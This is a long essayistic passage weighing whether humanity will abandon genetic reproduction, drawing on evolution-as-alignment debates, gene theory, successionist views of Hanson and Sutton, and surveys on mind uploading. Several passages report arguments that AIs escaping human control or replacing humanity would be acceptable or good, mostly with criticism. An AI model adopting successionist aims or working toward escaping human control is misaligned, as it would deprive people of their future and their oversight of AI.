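For most of Earth's history, *d* seems to be very low. Schmidt and Frank (2018), in *The Silurian Hypothesis*, concluded that we would be unlikely to find objects or fossils from an industrial civilisation more than about four million years old. Of all the dinosaurs that ever lived, we have only a few thousand nearly complete specimens, so a species that had existed only as long as ours has so far might have left no known fossils. Cities cover less than 1% of the Earth's surface, and geologists can examine only a tiny fraction of the surfaces that existed millions of years ago. The oldest large land surface still exposed, in the Negev Desert, is about 1.8 million years old.

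Chemical traces would last longer, but they could be easy to miss. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) note in *The Search for Technosignatures* that all the pollution of the industrial age so far would fit within a centimetre of sediment, and that we might not yet have noticed such a layer from an earlier civilisation. A species that stopped having children soon after it industrialised would leave a particularly thin layer.

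The record is much better for recent times. Archaeologists have found plenty of evidence of Neanderthals and other extinct humans, so they would probably have noticed a city-building species from the last few million years. But the last four million years are only 1% of the time that complex life has lived on land, which is about 400 million years. Even if we found ruins, it would be hard to tell whether their builders had stopped wanting children or had died in a plague.

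If an earlier species had become intelligent and gone on reproducing, as Cannell thinks such species usually would, its descendants might well still be here, and they would be harder to overlook than ruins. The absence of both descendants and ruins suggests that *n* is zero or close to it, in which case the record provides no evidence about *p*.

A commenter under Cannell's post disputed his inference on similar grounds, offering three possible explanations for the missing ruins. This kind of failure may be rare, intelligence itself may be rare, or intelligence may usually lead to "transcendence", after which biology no longer matters much, so the transition happens only once. The commenter said nobody knows which is right, but favoured a combination of the last two. The third is very close to what Yudkowsky predicts.

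There is also a selection effect. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out that observers can only find that their own species has survived up to the time they observe it. So even if 99 in 100 intelligent species eventually stopped reproducing, anyone discussing the matter would belong to a species that hadn't done so yet. Cannell acknowledges this effect in his post, and appeals to ruins because humans could have evolved among the remains of species that failed. That avoids only part of the problem, since an earlier species that abandoned biology and took over the planet might have prevented humans from evolving.

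### Whether the prediction is circular

Cannell objects most forcefully to people who cite the future abandonment of DNA as evidence that AI will turn out badly. In his parody of their reasoning, brains haven't failed evolution yet but are about to, because doom is coming, so evolution failed, and therefore doom is likely. He thinks evidence can come only from what has already happened. He compares this to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that revises its theories in response to new observations, never its own forecasts.

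TekhneMakre replied that people's stated and felt intentions are historical evidence about their intentions. TekhneMakre cited contraception and sperm banks, as well as people's revulsion at the thought of a humanity made up only of copies of themselves and their active hope of ending the era in which life spreads by copying DNA. These are all facts about the present. If a man keeps telling his friends that he will leave the village as soon as he can afford the train fare, predicting that he'll go isn't circular, and his still being there is only weak evidence that he'll stay.

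Cannell grants part of this. When a commenter asked about an AI whose inner workings showed that it was plotting to kill people, he agreed that observed mental states would be valid evidence. The commenter had in mind transhumanists who say they will give up their biological bodies at the first opportunity. Cannell also argued that such opinions are a poor guide to the future, as opinions from 1900 would have been to 2023. The doubt is reasonable, especially since the people who report these intentions mostly move in transhumanist circles, but it makes the evidence weak rather than circular.

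TekhneMakre also offered an explanation of why there are so many humans. People develop technology because it gives them power to get what they want, whatever that is, and for the time being this power also produces more copies of their DNA. Cannell objected that calling the increase temporary assumes that it will end. He is right, but the explanation holds without that assumption. A farmer who digs a canal to get a better harvest may be able to feed more children without caring how many copies of his genes there are.

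If TekhneMakre is right that population growth is a by-product, we should expect people who become richer and freer not to put most of their new resources into having descendants. One commenter observes that birth rates in most developed countries have long been low or below replacement, and that rich people buy yachts when they could be raising as many children as possible.

Cannell's charge holds against one version of the argument. Anyone who says that AI will escape human control because evolution failed to control humans, and that evolution failed because AI will soon wipe humans out, assumes the conclusion. A participant in the discussion of the 0.001% argument, who expected humans to become emulations and leave DNA behind, conceded this and declined to count replacement by AI as evidence. Predictions of uploading avoid the charge if they are based on people's present motives, but they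 can't then be cited as further evidence of those motives.

A reader of *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* turned the accusation around, saying that Cannell's own argument assumes AI risk isn't real. That is unfair to his claim about the past, because humans have already multiplied, whatever happens next. It is a fairer criticism of his forecast that AI development will go about as well as human evolution has, if the two processes are similar enough, because the forecast depends on that success continuing.

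A 2026 essay, *The Darwinian Honeymoon*, gives a reason to put less weight on such a record. The wild ancestors of chickens numbered perhaps tens of millions. People who kept chickens gave them extra food and protection from predators, and by 1700 there were maybe a billion. Later, people moved chickens into factory farms. The growth that made those farms possible had first benefited the chickens, so their long good fortune was no sign that it would last. The follow-up, *Clarifying the Darwinian Honeymoon*, doesn't claim that the same will happen to humans. It recommends discounting past success somewhat, and counting it as evidence about the future only to the extent that it exceeds what one would expect before a reversal.

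The essay is about welfare, and counting genes would not have revealed the disaster for chickens, because industrial farming needs enormous numbers of them. But its reasoning also applies to human DNA. Until now, anything that increased the number of people also spread their DNA, so the population would have grown in the same way whether or not people were willing to give up their DNA.

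## The case that descent would continue in another form

Cannell's forecast depends on some people continuing to have genetic children. According to another argument, the human line could continue even if nobody did. On this view, natural selection preserves self-copying information, and DNA is only the material that has carried it so far. If everyone moved to a different material and took the information along, the human line would continue, just as a novel does when its publisher stops printing it and sells a recording instead.

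People who argue this way can accept Yudkowsky's prediction that nearly everyone will stop passing on DNA and still deny that this would mean abandoning what natural selection favoured.

### Genes as information

The idea comes from biology. In *A Package of Information*, the evolutionary biologist George C. Williams (1996) argues that a gene is a pattern and DNA is only the medium, just as *Don Quixote* is the same book on paper, on a CD or read aloud. Williams also distinguishes what persists from what recurs. A coffee cup breaks, but people keep making them because the instructions survive. Hands and noses likewise recur in each generation, and only the instructions for making them persist.

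According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001), Williams defined a gene in 1966 as any hereditary information that selection favours or disfavours at several times the rate at which the information changes by itself. The definition does not mention DNA, so it covers information in any material that meets this condition.

Richard Dawkins built on Williams's work by distinguishing replicators from vehicles. A replicator is "anything in the universe of which copies are made". A vehicle is something replicators produce that helps them multiply by dealing with the outside world. A rabbit is a vehicle for its genes. The rabbit dies within a few years and its DNA molecules don't last either, but copying preserves the order of the letters in them. Whenever a cell copies a gene, each of the two resulting molecules keeps half of the old one, so after ten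 rounds only two of the 1,024 copies contain any of the original molecule.

Dawkins didn't believe life required DNA. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), he bet that all life evolves by the differential survival of replicating entities, even life based on "electronic reverberating circuits". Williams thought Dawkins still tied replicators too closely to DNA.

If Dawkins is right, digital creatures could evolve, but it doesn't follow that one could be the descendant of a particular couple. That requires a test of when one thing is a copy of another. In *The Replicator in Retrospect*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2000) counts Y as a replicate of X if the two are similar in the relevant respects and X helped to produce Y in a way that is responsible for the similarity. A photocopy passes this test, although the original page doesn't do the copying. A sequence that a designer arrived at by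 chance would fail, even if it matched the couple's letter for letter.

Descent can continue even if the material that carries the inherited information changes. A retrovirus copies its sequence from RNA into DNA and back again. A young bird that learns its song from its elders turns sound into structures in its brain and later back into sound.

The test excludes a great deal. A girl's thumbs resemble her father's, but his thumbs didn't cause hers to be that shape, so thumbs are not replicators. Godfrey-Smith warns that if every part that reliably reappears in each generation counted, the concept of a replicator would be so broad that it would seem to collapse.

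### Whether a total rewrite loses anything

Patel's first response to the DNA-replacement offer was that the genes might still be passed on, and Yudkowsky ruled that out by specifying a complete rewrite. One forum reply to the interview tries to reopen the possibility by arguing that the gene, too, is only a vehicle, and that selection acts on whatever information enables an organism to survive and reproduce. On this view, if the rewritten child can do both as well as before, all of that information has survived, and the lost DNA sequence never mattered.

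This is partly right. Different DNA sequences can do the same job, and selection can't favour one over another if their effects are identical. But selection also depends on who descends from whom. Suppose a fox kills a rabbit, and an unrelated rabbit that is just as fertile takes over the burrow. The burrow still has a rabbit equally able to survive and breed, so by the forum author's standard nothing has been lost. But the first rabbit's genes have lost out to the second's, and natural selection consists of events like this.

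By Godfrey-Smith's test, a total rewrite copies none of the parents' genes, but it might copy things that ordinary reproduction doesn't. A mother's eyes don't normally cause her daughter's eyes, since both come from genes. In Yudkowsky's version, the designer would have to study the mother's eyes and reproduce them without copying her genes, so the eyes themselves would become replicators. A scar could pass to the child as easily as an eye colour. This is a kind of descent, but it works differently from the descent that produced human beings.

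### Genomes on file and in simulation

Cannell takes the more cautious view that the genetic sequence does matter and could survive on computers. When a commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment* predicted that humans would soon end DNA-based life or reduce it to a small fraction of all life, Cannell replied that "DNA" obviously meant the information rather than the physical medium. He suggested that all of this information could be stored compactly on digital computers and then multiply enormously inside simulations, including simulations of our ancestors, as computing spread into space. He conceded that if only literal DNA molecules count, his hopes for the future are somewhat at odds with evolution, although he was about to have a child.

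At two bits a letter, a human genome takes up about 750 megabytes, less than a trillionth of the space that a complete map of a human brain would take up. Anyone with enough storage for an upload would also have room for their genome.

But the low cost also makes the number of copies meaningless. A company could back up one childless man's genome a billion times, and by a simple count of sequences he would have left more copies than any father in history. This is like Yudkowsky's example of the gallon jar of DNA, except that the copies are stored on disks.

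Biologists have ways to exclude such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dawkins calls a replicator active if it influences its own chances of being copied, as a gene that strengthens the immune system does. The company's files are not active, because it copies them on a schedule whatever sequences they contain. Williams's definition also excludes them, because selection isn't favouring one file over another. The genome on the disk has the right sequence, but no cell is reading it. The encyclopedia quotes a warning from the philosopher James Griesemer that a theory of evolution that leaves out all reference to matter and mechanism may no longer explain what causes what in living things.

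Simulation is a better candidate. If a program modelled bodies in enough detail for simulated genomes to build them, and the simulated people had children, then a gene that kept them healthy would leave more copies than its rivals. Such a gene would be active and would also meet Williams's definition. Uploading as usually conceived wouldn't achieve this, because an emulated brain doesn't need a genome.

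Somebody would also have to want to run such simulations. The same commenter expected posthumans to devote a lot of computing to people enjoying play, sex and adventure. Evolution gave humans a taste for these things, the commenter said, but success by evolution's standard would require a future full of programs striving to make as many copies of themselves as possible. Cannell answered that any simulation of our ancestors would naturally be full of such striving. He may be right about a faithful simulation, but the number of simulated genomes would then depend on how much posthumans cared about history.

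### Katja Grace on existence

The AI researcher Katja Grace goes further than Cannell and treats even copying as optional. She argues that natural selection, in the broadest sense, favours whatever tends to exist. This includes genes that help their carriers to breed, but also ideas that stay in the mind, tools that people can easily copy, and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. On this view, if selection shaped humans for anything, it shaped them to exist.

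By that standard, she thinks humans are doing astonishingly well. She sees a large risk that they will destroy themselves, but also a decent chance that humanity, or some important part of it, will spread to other galaxies and last for a very long time. This surprises her because very few things can take over a universe, and one might have expected human motives, a bundle of urges that worked 200,000 years ago, to fail in the modern world.

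Several readers objected. One called the argument group selection under another name and said, as TekhneMakre had to Cannell, that selection favors relative fitness. The Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population, has no term for total existence. The objection is right about how genes spread, but Grace had said she was using "natural selection" in an unusually wide sense.

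A stronger objection is that survival and expansion help with nearly any aim, which removes her reason for surprise. A civilisation that cared only about music would still need to stay alive, and would probably want more planets so that it could make more music. Humans may reach other galaxies for similar reasons, even if selection never gave them a wish to exist as a species.

Another reader distinguished humanity from individual humans. Many people want to leave something that lasts, such as a song, a mausoleum or a child. For most of them this is one wish among many, and often a means to status. Humanity as a whole may fit what natural selection favours, but the reader thought this claim was nearly empty, since an evolving population is just natural selection in progress.

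TekhneMakre had drawn a related distinction in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. "General Evolution" is the tendency of self-spreading patterns, such as genes, viruses and catchy ideas, to predominate. A "Lineage Evolution" is the history of selection along one branch of the tree of life, from the first organism to a single living species. TekhneMakre argues that nearly all the selection that shaped humans happened within their own lineage, and that General Evolution is so weak that it makes little sense to ask whether anyone is aligned with it. Cannell compares the species to a corporation, in which most innovation may come from rivalry between employees while the firm as a whole pursues profit. The comparison supports his argument less than he suggests, because a firm's owners can dismiss managers for losing money, and nothing comparable supervises a species.

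### Definitions that past evolution cannot separate

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that anyone can say which definition is the true one. In the comments on *Evolution Solved Alignment*, he observes that the history of life so far is exactly what we would see if evolution rewarded genes for the number of their future copies in DNA molecules. It would look the same if copies in accurate simulations also counted, or copies in any format that works like DNA, whatever its chemistry. He says infinitely many other objectives fit equally well. If humans switched to another molecule or uploaded themselves, the resulting future would score very highly on some of these objectives and zero on others.

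Suppose a shop that stocks only umbrellas pays a bonus to whoever sells the most. You couldn't tell from its records whether the bonus is for selling umbrellas or for selling anything, and the difference won't matter until the shop starts stocking hats. An employee could then ask the owner. Natural selection has no owner to ask, and Godfrey-Smith would say that the equivalent question about it has no answer. He holds that there are facts about which things survived and multiplied, but no further fact about which of them was the "ultimate beneficiary".

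Byrnes used these futures to show that Cannell's verdict on a digital future depends on a choice between definitions, and that past events can't settle that choice. Cannell replied that none of these futures has happened, so they aren't evidence, but Byrnes was not predicting any of them.

The tie isn't quite as complete as Byrnes suggests. Retroviruses have evolved while moving between RNA and DNA, which is some reason to think selection can follow a sequence across materials. Total number of copies and relative frequency have also diverged in the past, since a gene can become more common within a species while the species shrinks, as TekhneMakre's example of genes A and B showed. But no human genome has yet been carried by anything other than DNA, so in our own lineage molecules and sequences have always gone together.

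The table applies four definitions to six choices. It assumes that the parents or uploads have no other children, that other people still reproduce genetically, and that the new children and digital minds can produce successors.

| Choice | DNA molecules | Sequence information | Relative frequency in the human gene pool | Any self-copying pattern descended from humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily edited child | Continue | Continues, apart from the edits | Kept variants stay in the pool; replaced ones lose ground | Continues |
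| Same sequence in a new molecule | End | Continues | Depends on whether the child can have children with people who have DNA | Continues |
| Total rewrite | End | Ends | Parents' variants lose ground | Continues |
| Upload with genome on file | End | Continues, if an unused file counts | The person's variants lose ground | Continues |
| Upload without it | End | Ends | The person's variants lose ground | Continues |
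| Newly designed digital child | End | Ends | Parents' variants lose ground | Continues, if upbringing counts as descent |

Counting sequences instead of molecules reverses the table's answer for the same sequence in a new molecule and, more doubtfully, for the upload with a genome on file, but not for the total rewrite. So although Williams's idea of the gene has good biological reasons behind it, it doesn't show that parents who took Yudkowsky's offer would still be passing on their genes. Their child counts as a continuation only by the standard in the last column, which also includes a newly designed digital child, one of the roboticist Hans Moravec's "mind children".

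Relative frequency is the best description of what selection promotes within a species. By that measure, the first couples to leave DNA behind lose out, because their gene variants become rarer relative to everyone else's. But relative frequency becomes a poor guide as more people follow them. Suppose one person in a thousand carries a variant that makes people dislike the thought of leaving their bodies, and everyone without it uploads. The variant's frequency rises from 0.1% to 100%, even though the breeding population falls from eight billion to eight million and the number of carriers stays the same.

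If the remaining eight million then upload too, the gene's relative frequency is zero carriers divided by a population of zero, which is undefined. A commenter on Cannell's post said that a gene that cut a population from a million to ten but was present in all ten would get the highest possible score, and that it was unclear what score it would get if the species died out. Another commenter had argued that selection isn't directed at avoiding extinction, so a measure of what selection promotes needn't treat extinction as a failure. That is a fair defence of relative frequency as a biological measure, but it also means the measure can't be used to judge a world in which everybody has given up DNA.

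### What would count as failure

The last column records a success in every case. The commenter who disagreed with Cannell about simulations warned him that if "DNA" is defined broadly enough, almost any future is a success for evolution. If people built machines that killed everyone and then multiplied, the last column would still record a success, because the machines would be self-copying patterns descended from human designs. A reader of Grace's argument took the broadest definition to its limit, arguing that every process leads to success because the universe will eventually run down to a uniform heat, which is an extremely persistent state.

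Some people accept this. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* wrote of natural selection that "We can never be misaligned with it", because it is simply what happens. The position is consistent, but it can't reassure anyone who wonders whether humans will stay true to what selection favoured, because it would hold whatever humans did.

Cannell's standard allows for failure, since he counts extinction as one, but his suggestion about stored genomes weakens that standard. If every human died and left a working archive of eight billion genomes, nothing would be lost under a standard that counts sequences wherever they are. To call this outcome a failure, Cannell would have to require that genomes build people who can have children, and an upload with its genome on file doesn't meet that requirement.

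## The case for welcoming non-biological successors

Some people who expect genetic reproduction to shrink or end see no reason to regret it. They would be glad to leave the world to machines wiser or happier than we are, even if nobody's genes survived in any form. The AI researcher Andrew Critch named this view successionism, according to *Alignment and succession*, an essay by one of its critics. Its supporters range from those who think replacing humans could be acceptable to those who think people should bring it about.

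### Culture as a second inheritance

Moravec made an early version of this case in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that people rely on both their genes and a fast-growing body of culture, which they keep in their nervous systems, in libraries and above all in computers. Culture still needs people to maintain it, though machines do more of that work every year. Moravec expected machines to become able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help. Our DNA would then "find itself out of a job", he wrote, because culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next.

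Moravec expected cultural change to sweep humans aside and their own "artificial progeny" to take over, yet he insisted that this would not be oblivion. He also thought that the reshuffling of genes across generations probably suits the genes but is devastating for the mind. When a woman dies, her genes usually live on in new combinations in her children and other relatives, but much of what she spent her life learning is lost.

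That complaint supports uploading better than it supports the takeover he predicted. An upload might preserve what a particular woman knew about keeping bees, but a civilisation of newly built machines could lose that knowledge even if it inherited every library on Earth.

The economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, took up Moravec's phrase in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), an essay for Quillette. Hanson defines your "genes" as whatever parts of you code for your and your descendants' behaviour. By that definition, he says, most human "genes" have been in culture for at least ten thousand years. Developers are now giving AIs a tendency to express and value things like laughter, friendship, law and liberty, which those AIs will tend to pass on to the AIs they help build. Hanson concludes that future human-level AIs are "literally our descendants", and that anyone who instinctively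 wants to fight them for being strange is making an evolutionary mistake.

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a reply on a blog about memetics (the study of how ideas spread), argues that this passage makes a basic confusion. The passage certainly conflates genetic and cultural inheritance. A child's DNA comes from two people, while a joke or a law can come from anyone. An AI that learned about friendship from the writing of millions of strangers is no more your descendant than your neighbour's. Natural selection favours people who help their own descendants over other people's, so an heir that belongs equally to everybody gives nobody an advantage. Hanson could still reasonably say that AIs with our better qualities deserve a welcome, but he could not use natural selection to support that view.

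Hanson also compares creating AI to settling space. He thinks it would be a mistake for people on Earth to ban space travel because the settlers' descendants might one day outnumber and kill them. Until somebody leaves, there are no space people to be hostile to, only different kinds of possible descendants. AIs, he says, are descendants who will expand into the space of possible minds. He allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than others. Applied to AI, this exception covers a great many people, because parents of ordinary children could easily expect those children to do worse than machines in a world that machines dominate.

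Hanson does care whether there is a next generation. In *Future Generations*, an episode of the podcast Minds Almost Meeting, the philosopher Agnes Callard said it would be horrifying to learn that nobody would ever become pregnant again, and Hanson agreed. In the film they were discussing, nothing replaces the missing children. His agreement is therefore compatible with the essay if he wants someone to come after us and doesn't much mind what they are made of.

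### Whether it will happen and whether it should

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (in which an AI learns from rewards by trial and error), holds versions of three separate claims: that machines will succeed us, that it would be permissible to let them, and that it would be good.

In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton argues that succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable. His argument has four premises. No government or organisation gives humanity a single agreed view of how to run the world. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, and they won't stop at the human level. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

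Even if every step is right, the conclusion is about who holds power, not whether humans have children. Augmented humans might have genetic children, and so might ordinary humans ruled by machines. As Sutton notes, most people have never had much influence over who controls nation states or atom bombs, and they have still had children. *Alignment and succession* distinguishes "control successionism", the view that humans shouldn't be the ones steering the future, from "experiential successionism", the view that a universe in which only AIs had experiences could be good, perhaps better than a human future. Someone could accept control successionism and still hope for many human births.

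Sutton has argued that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. He told Patel that being here first should not make humans feel entitled to a good position. He also said that change should be voluntary, not imposed on others. This condition is hard to reconcile with his prediction that no one can prevent succession, because people who object to it would get it anyway. The condition is much easier to meet for reproduction alone, since one couple could have a digital child while another had a genetic one.

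Sutton thinks succession is good because he sees it as the next stage in the development of the universe. In his account, dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed minds. He points out that people can already make new intelligent beings by having children, but without understanding how intelligence works. Designers who did understand it could change it in different ways and at different speeds. He thinks humans should be proud of starting this transition. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he called the outcome an "unalloyed good" at an event in Singapore.

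Sutton's position is very different from Hanson's. He expects that future AIs may not be copies of anything, because AIs will design other AIs from scratch. Under Godfrey-Smith's test, which requires a copy to owe its likeness to the original, descent could then stop. Sutton's view doesn't depend on descent continuing. He told Patel that we can choose whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified that they are not us, though he found it odd that such a strong feeling could be a choice.

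Patel accepted the four steps but didn't find the conclusion comforting. Nazis were human too, he said, and people would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis however closely related they were. Sutton replied that people's attitudes to change depend a lot on how good they think the present is, and that he thinks it is "pretty bad". That may explain why he accepts the risk, but a bad present doesn't make any particular replacement an improvement. Patel made a similar point with the example of the Bolshevik Revolution, where Russians unhappy with the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of change they were supporting.

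Nina Panickssery objects for a different reason in *Why I am not a successionist*. She grants that a theory of value in which only biological humans count would be hard to defend. But she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family, and she wouldn't have her relatives killed or sterilised to make room for smarter and kinder people. She would, however, accept very gradual change in which each generation comes from the last and endorses what follows. She might even accept a perfect simulation in which her uploaded family evolved extremely fast, if everyone in it lived a full life. So she seems to mind replacement much more than the loss of DNA.

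One of her readers can't really imagine being content with the extinction of the humans now alive, but could endorse a future in which humanity chose to give up most biological reproduction and brought new people into the world by other means. Another thinks it plausible that most people, after reflection, would come to regard deliberately having an unenhanced child as a form of child abuse. If they did, permission to stop having genetic children could become a duty to stop, and people who went on having them when alternatives were available would have good reason to worry.

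### "Digital eugenics" and the problem of the copy

The harshest criticism comes from the philosopher and historian Émile Torres, whose *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (2025) applies the term "digital eugenics" to the wish to do away with biology altogether, by uploading people or by building separate AIs to replace them. Twentieth-century eugenicists wanted certain human groups to dominate the others, and in Torres's view their successors want a new species to take over.

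Torres also warns that the word "extinction" is ambiguous. Torres uses "terminal extinction" to mean that our species dies out, and "final extinction" to mean that it does so without leaving successors. Someone who promises to prevent human extinction may mean only the final kind, and may count machines as human for that purpose. Listeners could then agree, without realizing it, to a plan under which no child would ever inherit DNA again. The warning is fair, and it also applies to Hanson's use of "descendants".

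The comparison with eugenics is less convincing. It fits a plan to replace everybody whether they like it or not, but a couple who choose a digital child don't stop anyone else from having a genetic one. Torres also calls the whole project antihumanist. In *The penalty of Adams*, a review of two other critical books, Ćirković (2026) calls the pairing of transhumanism with antihumanism a "false symmetry". Not all transhumanists want to leave biology. Torres quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who hopes for a radically transformed and immortal body but says of uploading, "I'd rather have my body."

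In any case, Torres doubts that uploading would let anyone survive. Torres cites the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who considers it an expensive and technologically sophisticated form of suicide. Torres's own argument starts from the possibility of running two copies of the same uploaded mind, one in France and one in China. If both were you, you would be in two places at once, and if one died, you would be both alive and dead. Torres considers this incoherent and concludes that nobody can upload a self.

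*Killed by bad philosophy* gives the opposite view. It imagines people in 2110 wondering why their grandparents turned down brain preservation and uploading, and concluding that bad philosophy killed them because they couldn't accept that they were physical machines. But accepting this doesn't settle whether an upload would be the same person, since two identical cars are both physical machines and are still two cars. Torres's argument is also incomplete, because it shows at most that two copies running at once can't both be the original person, and leaves open whether a single copy could be. A woman who wants her memories and unfinished work to carry on may not care much whether philosophers would call the result her.

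The dispute matters to someone deciding whether to upload in order to go on living. It doesn't affect the case for digital children, since no parent expects a child to be the same person as they are, or the case for the successors whom Hanson and Sutton welcome.

### Who believes this, and why

In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, first published in the Guardian, the science journalist Laura Spinney (2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner party where all the guests worked in AI. She heard about it from a European researcher who was there. The host marvelled that those present were "the last generation of humans who will need to think about procreating biologically", and said they were lucky to live at a time when they could simply upload their consciousnesses instead.

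This is an anecdote, paraphrased by a guest. It doesn't show how many people at the table agreed, let alone how many elsewhere would. The host was wrong about the technology, because nobody can yet upload a human being. The host also treated uploading as a substitute for having children, although it is an alternative to dying and leaves the wish for a child unchanged.

Torres reports a similar account from the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier. Lanier told Vox that he meets many people in AI who think it would be good to wipe out humanity, and that some don't want a "bio baby" because it might attach them to the biological world. If Lanier has understood them correctly, these people reject genetic reproduction on principle. But he criticizes their views and gives no names or numbers.

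Other accounts suggest that such people are rare. Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, holds invitation-only symposia on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. When a speaker at the September 2025 meeting in New York proposed keeping AI as a tool, Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him, according to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*. A Wall Street Journal essay quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* calls the position niche, with some influential believers. *Alignment and succession* likewise describes successionists as few but gaining influence among the people closest to AI development.

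*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) suggests that the idea might spread there because it relieves the discomfort of people who are building AI while knowing the arguments that it could be catastrophic. They want to think of themselves as good, they are sad at the prospect of becoming obsolete, and they would like to be on the winning side. A story in which AIs are our children and rightful heirs helps with all three. Kulveit thinks such a story can arise without anyone designing it, as people recombine old ideas, including Moravec's, and repeat the versions that relieve the most discomfort.

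Kulveit sets aside whether the ideas are true, so his explanation can't show that they are false. People can also find comfort in believing that humans will always matter most. But if he is right, an AI developer's enthusiasm for successors may be better evidence of the strain of the job than of what people in general would want on reflection. He argues separately that successionism is wrong, partly because most humans want their children to inherit the future and would give that up only if forced or tricked. He also notes that its defenders often retreat to the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, when they need to show that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good.

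The clearest first-hand statement comes from a commenter on *Alignment and succession*, who wants to go on existing but doesn't care at all about continuing a "line of existence". The commenter feels no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to a civilisation of AIs. They also plan to have no children, though the reason they give is that they would rather spend the time on other work.

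One sincere case like this proves that a mind shaped by natural selection can consider whether to continue its genes and decide against it. Patel, who readily said he would take the DNA-replacement offer, is arguably another. But even a hundred more cases from the same dinners, symposia and forums would not show how common this choice is among eight billion people. Only surveys of the wider public could begin to estimate that.

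## What people say they want from uploading, long life and digital children

Pollsters and psychologists have asked thousands of people about uploading and much longer lives, usually whether the technology is acceptable, whether they would want it for themselves, or whether an upload would still be the same person. Hardly anyone has asked whether people would give up having genetic children in return. The surveys are only indirect evidence on that question, since someone who wants a much longer life followed by uploading could still have genetic children.

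### Whether an upload would be the same person

Someone who thinks uploading would kill them has little reason to choose it as a way to live longer. In autumn 2020, 1,785 professional philosophers, about 23% of those invited, completed a survey of their opinions. One question described a digital emulation replacing a person's brain and offered the answers "survival" and "death". Of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered it, 54% accepted or leaned toward death, 27.5% accepted or leaned toward survival, and the rest gave some other answer.

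Some of this doubt arises even when no computer is involved. In the same survey, 40% of respondents said that a teletransporter that rebuilds a traveller from new matter would also kill the traveller, while 35% said the traveller would survive.

In a forum discussion about evolution and AI, one commenter suspected that most people would refuse to upload, citing the low share of philosophers who consider it survival. Another replied that uploading is merely unfamiliar, and that the many science fiction enthusiasts who feel differently show that the reluctance is cultural. This second commenter had in mind a gradual procedure that replaces neurons one at a time while the patient stays awake and can report problems. The first commenter liked that better but would still stop short of complete replacement, for fear of losing conscious experience without anyone noticing. The first commenter also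 thought many people would refuse if the procedure stopped them from having children, a possibility the question put to philosophers didn't mention.

Even people who hope to be revived by technology disagree about whether an upload would be them. Cryonics means freezing a body or brain after death in the hope of reviving the person later, and uploading is one proposed method of revival. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) cites a survey in which about half of cryonicists felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2* reports that 43% of respondents cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. It calls this baffling and questions whether these people would be as happy to take a 1% risk of dying now as to impose the same risk on the simulated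 person two centuries later.

A couple considering a digital child could agree with the 54% and go ahead anyway.

### Approving of uploading and wanting it

For *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology* (2018), Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues ran four studies with 952 participants in the United States and Finland. Participants read a story, modelled on one by Moravec, about a scientist who puts tiny machines into his body. The machines replace his neurons one by one and copy each neuron to a computer. Then the machines shut down, his body goes limp, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated statements such as "What the scientist did should be illegal" on a seven-point scale. None of the ratings measured whether participants would upload themselves.

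In a public library near Helsinki, 160 visitors read versions in which the scientist moved into a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. The destination had no significant effect on approval. Whether his heart stopped or kept beating also made no measurable difference among another 221 visitors.

The reader's own outlook mattered more. In all four studies, science fiction fans approved more, and people who cared about purity as a moral value approved less. But among 303 Finnish students in the last study, interest in science fiction, concern for purity and sensitivity to sexual disgust together explained only 9% of the variation in approval. In a later study of 1,007 people, approval was lowest among those who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their existence mattered.

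The link with sexual disgust, which appeared in two of the four studies, surprised the researchers. *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018) reports Laakasuo's suggestion that the link may make sense because nobody can biologically procreate with a person who has digitised their brain. This is the closest the research comes to genetic reproduction. However, Laakasuo thought of this explanation after seeing the results, and the ratings concerned the scientist's conduct, not children.

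The first of the studies is also a weak test of Yudkowsky's claim that smarter people would be more likely to accept an offer that sounds weird, and its results don't support the claim. Among 268 Americans, level of education didn't predict what they thought of the scientist. People who enjoyed careful reasoning disapproved of him less, but that link disappeared once the researchers took concern for purity into account. The test is weak because enjoying reasoning isn't the same as being intelligent, and the study asked about uploading, not the DNA-replacement offer.

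The best figures for the general public come from the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds. Between May and July 2023 it surveyed 1,099 American adults, selected and weighted to match the census. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) gives the wording of two questions about uploading. One gave arguments for and against (uploads might escape disease and use fewer resources, but might no longer be truly human) and asked respondents to place themselves on a scale between them. The other asked whether they supported "humans using advanced technology in the future to upload their minds into computers". According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 59% opposed uploading. The survey's agreement figures leave out people with no opinion, so the share of all adults opposed may be lower.

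Both questions are about humans in general. A person could oppose uploading for humanity and still accept it if their own heart were failing.

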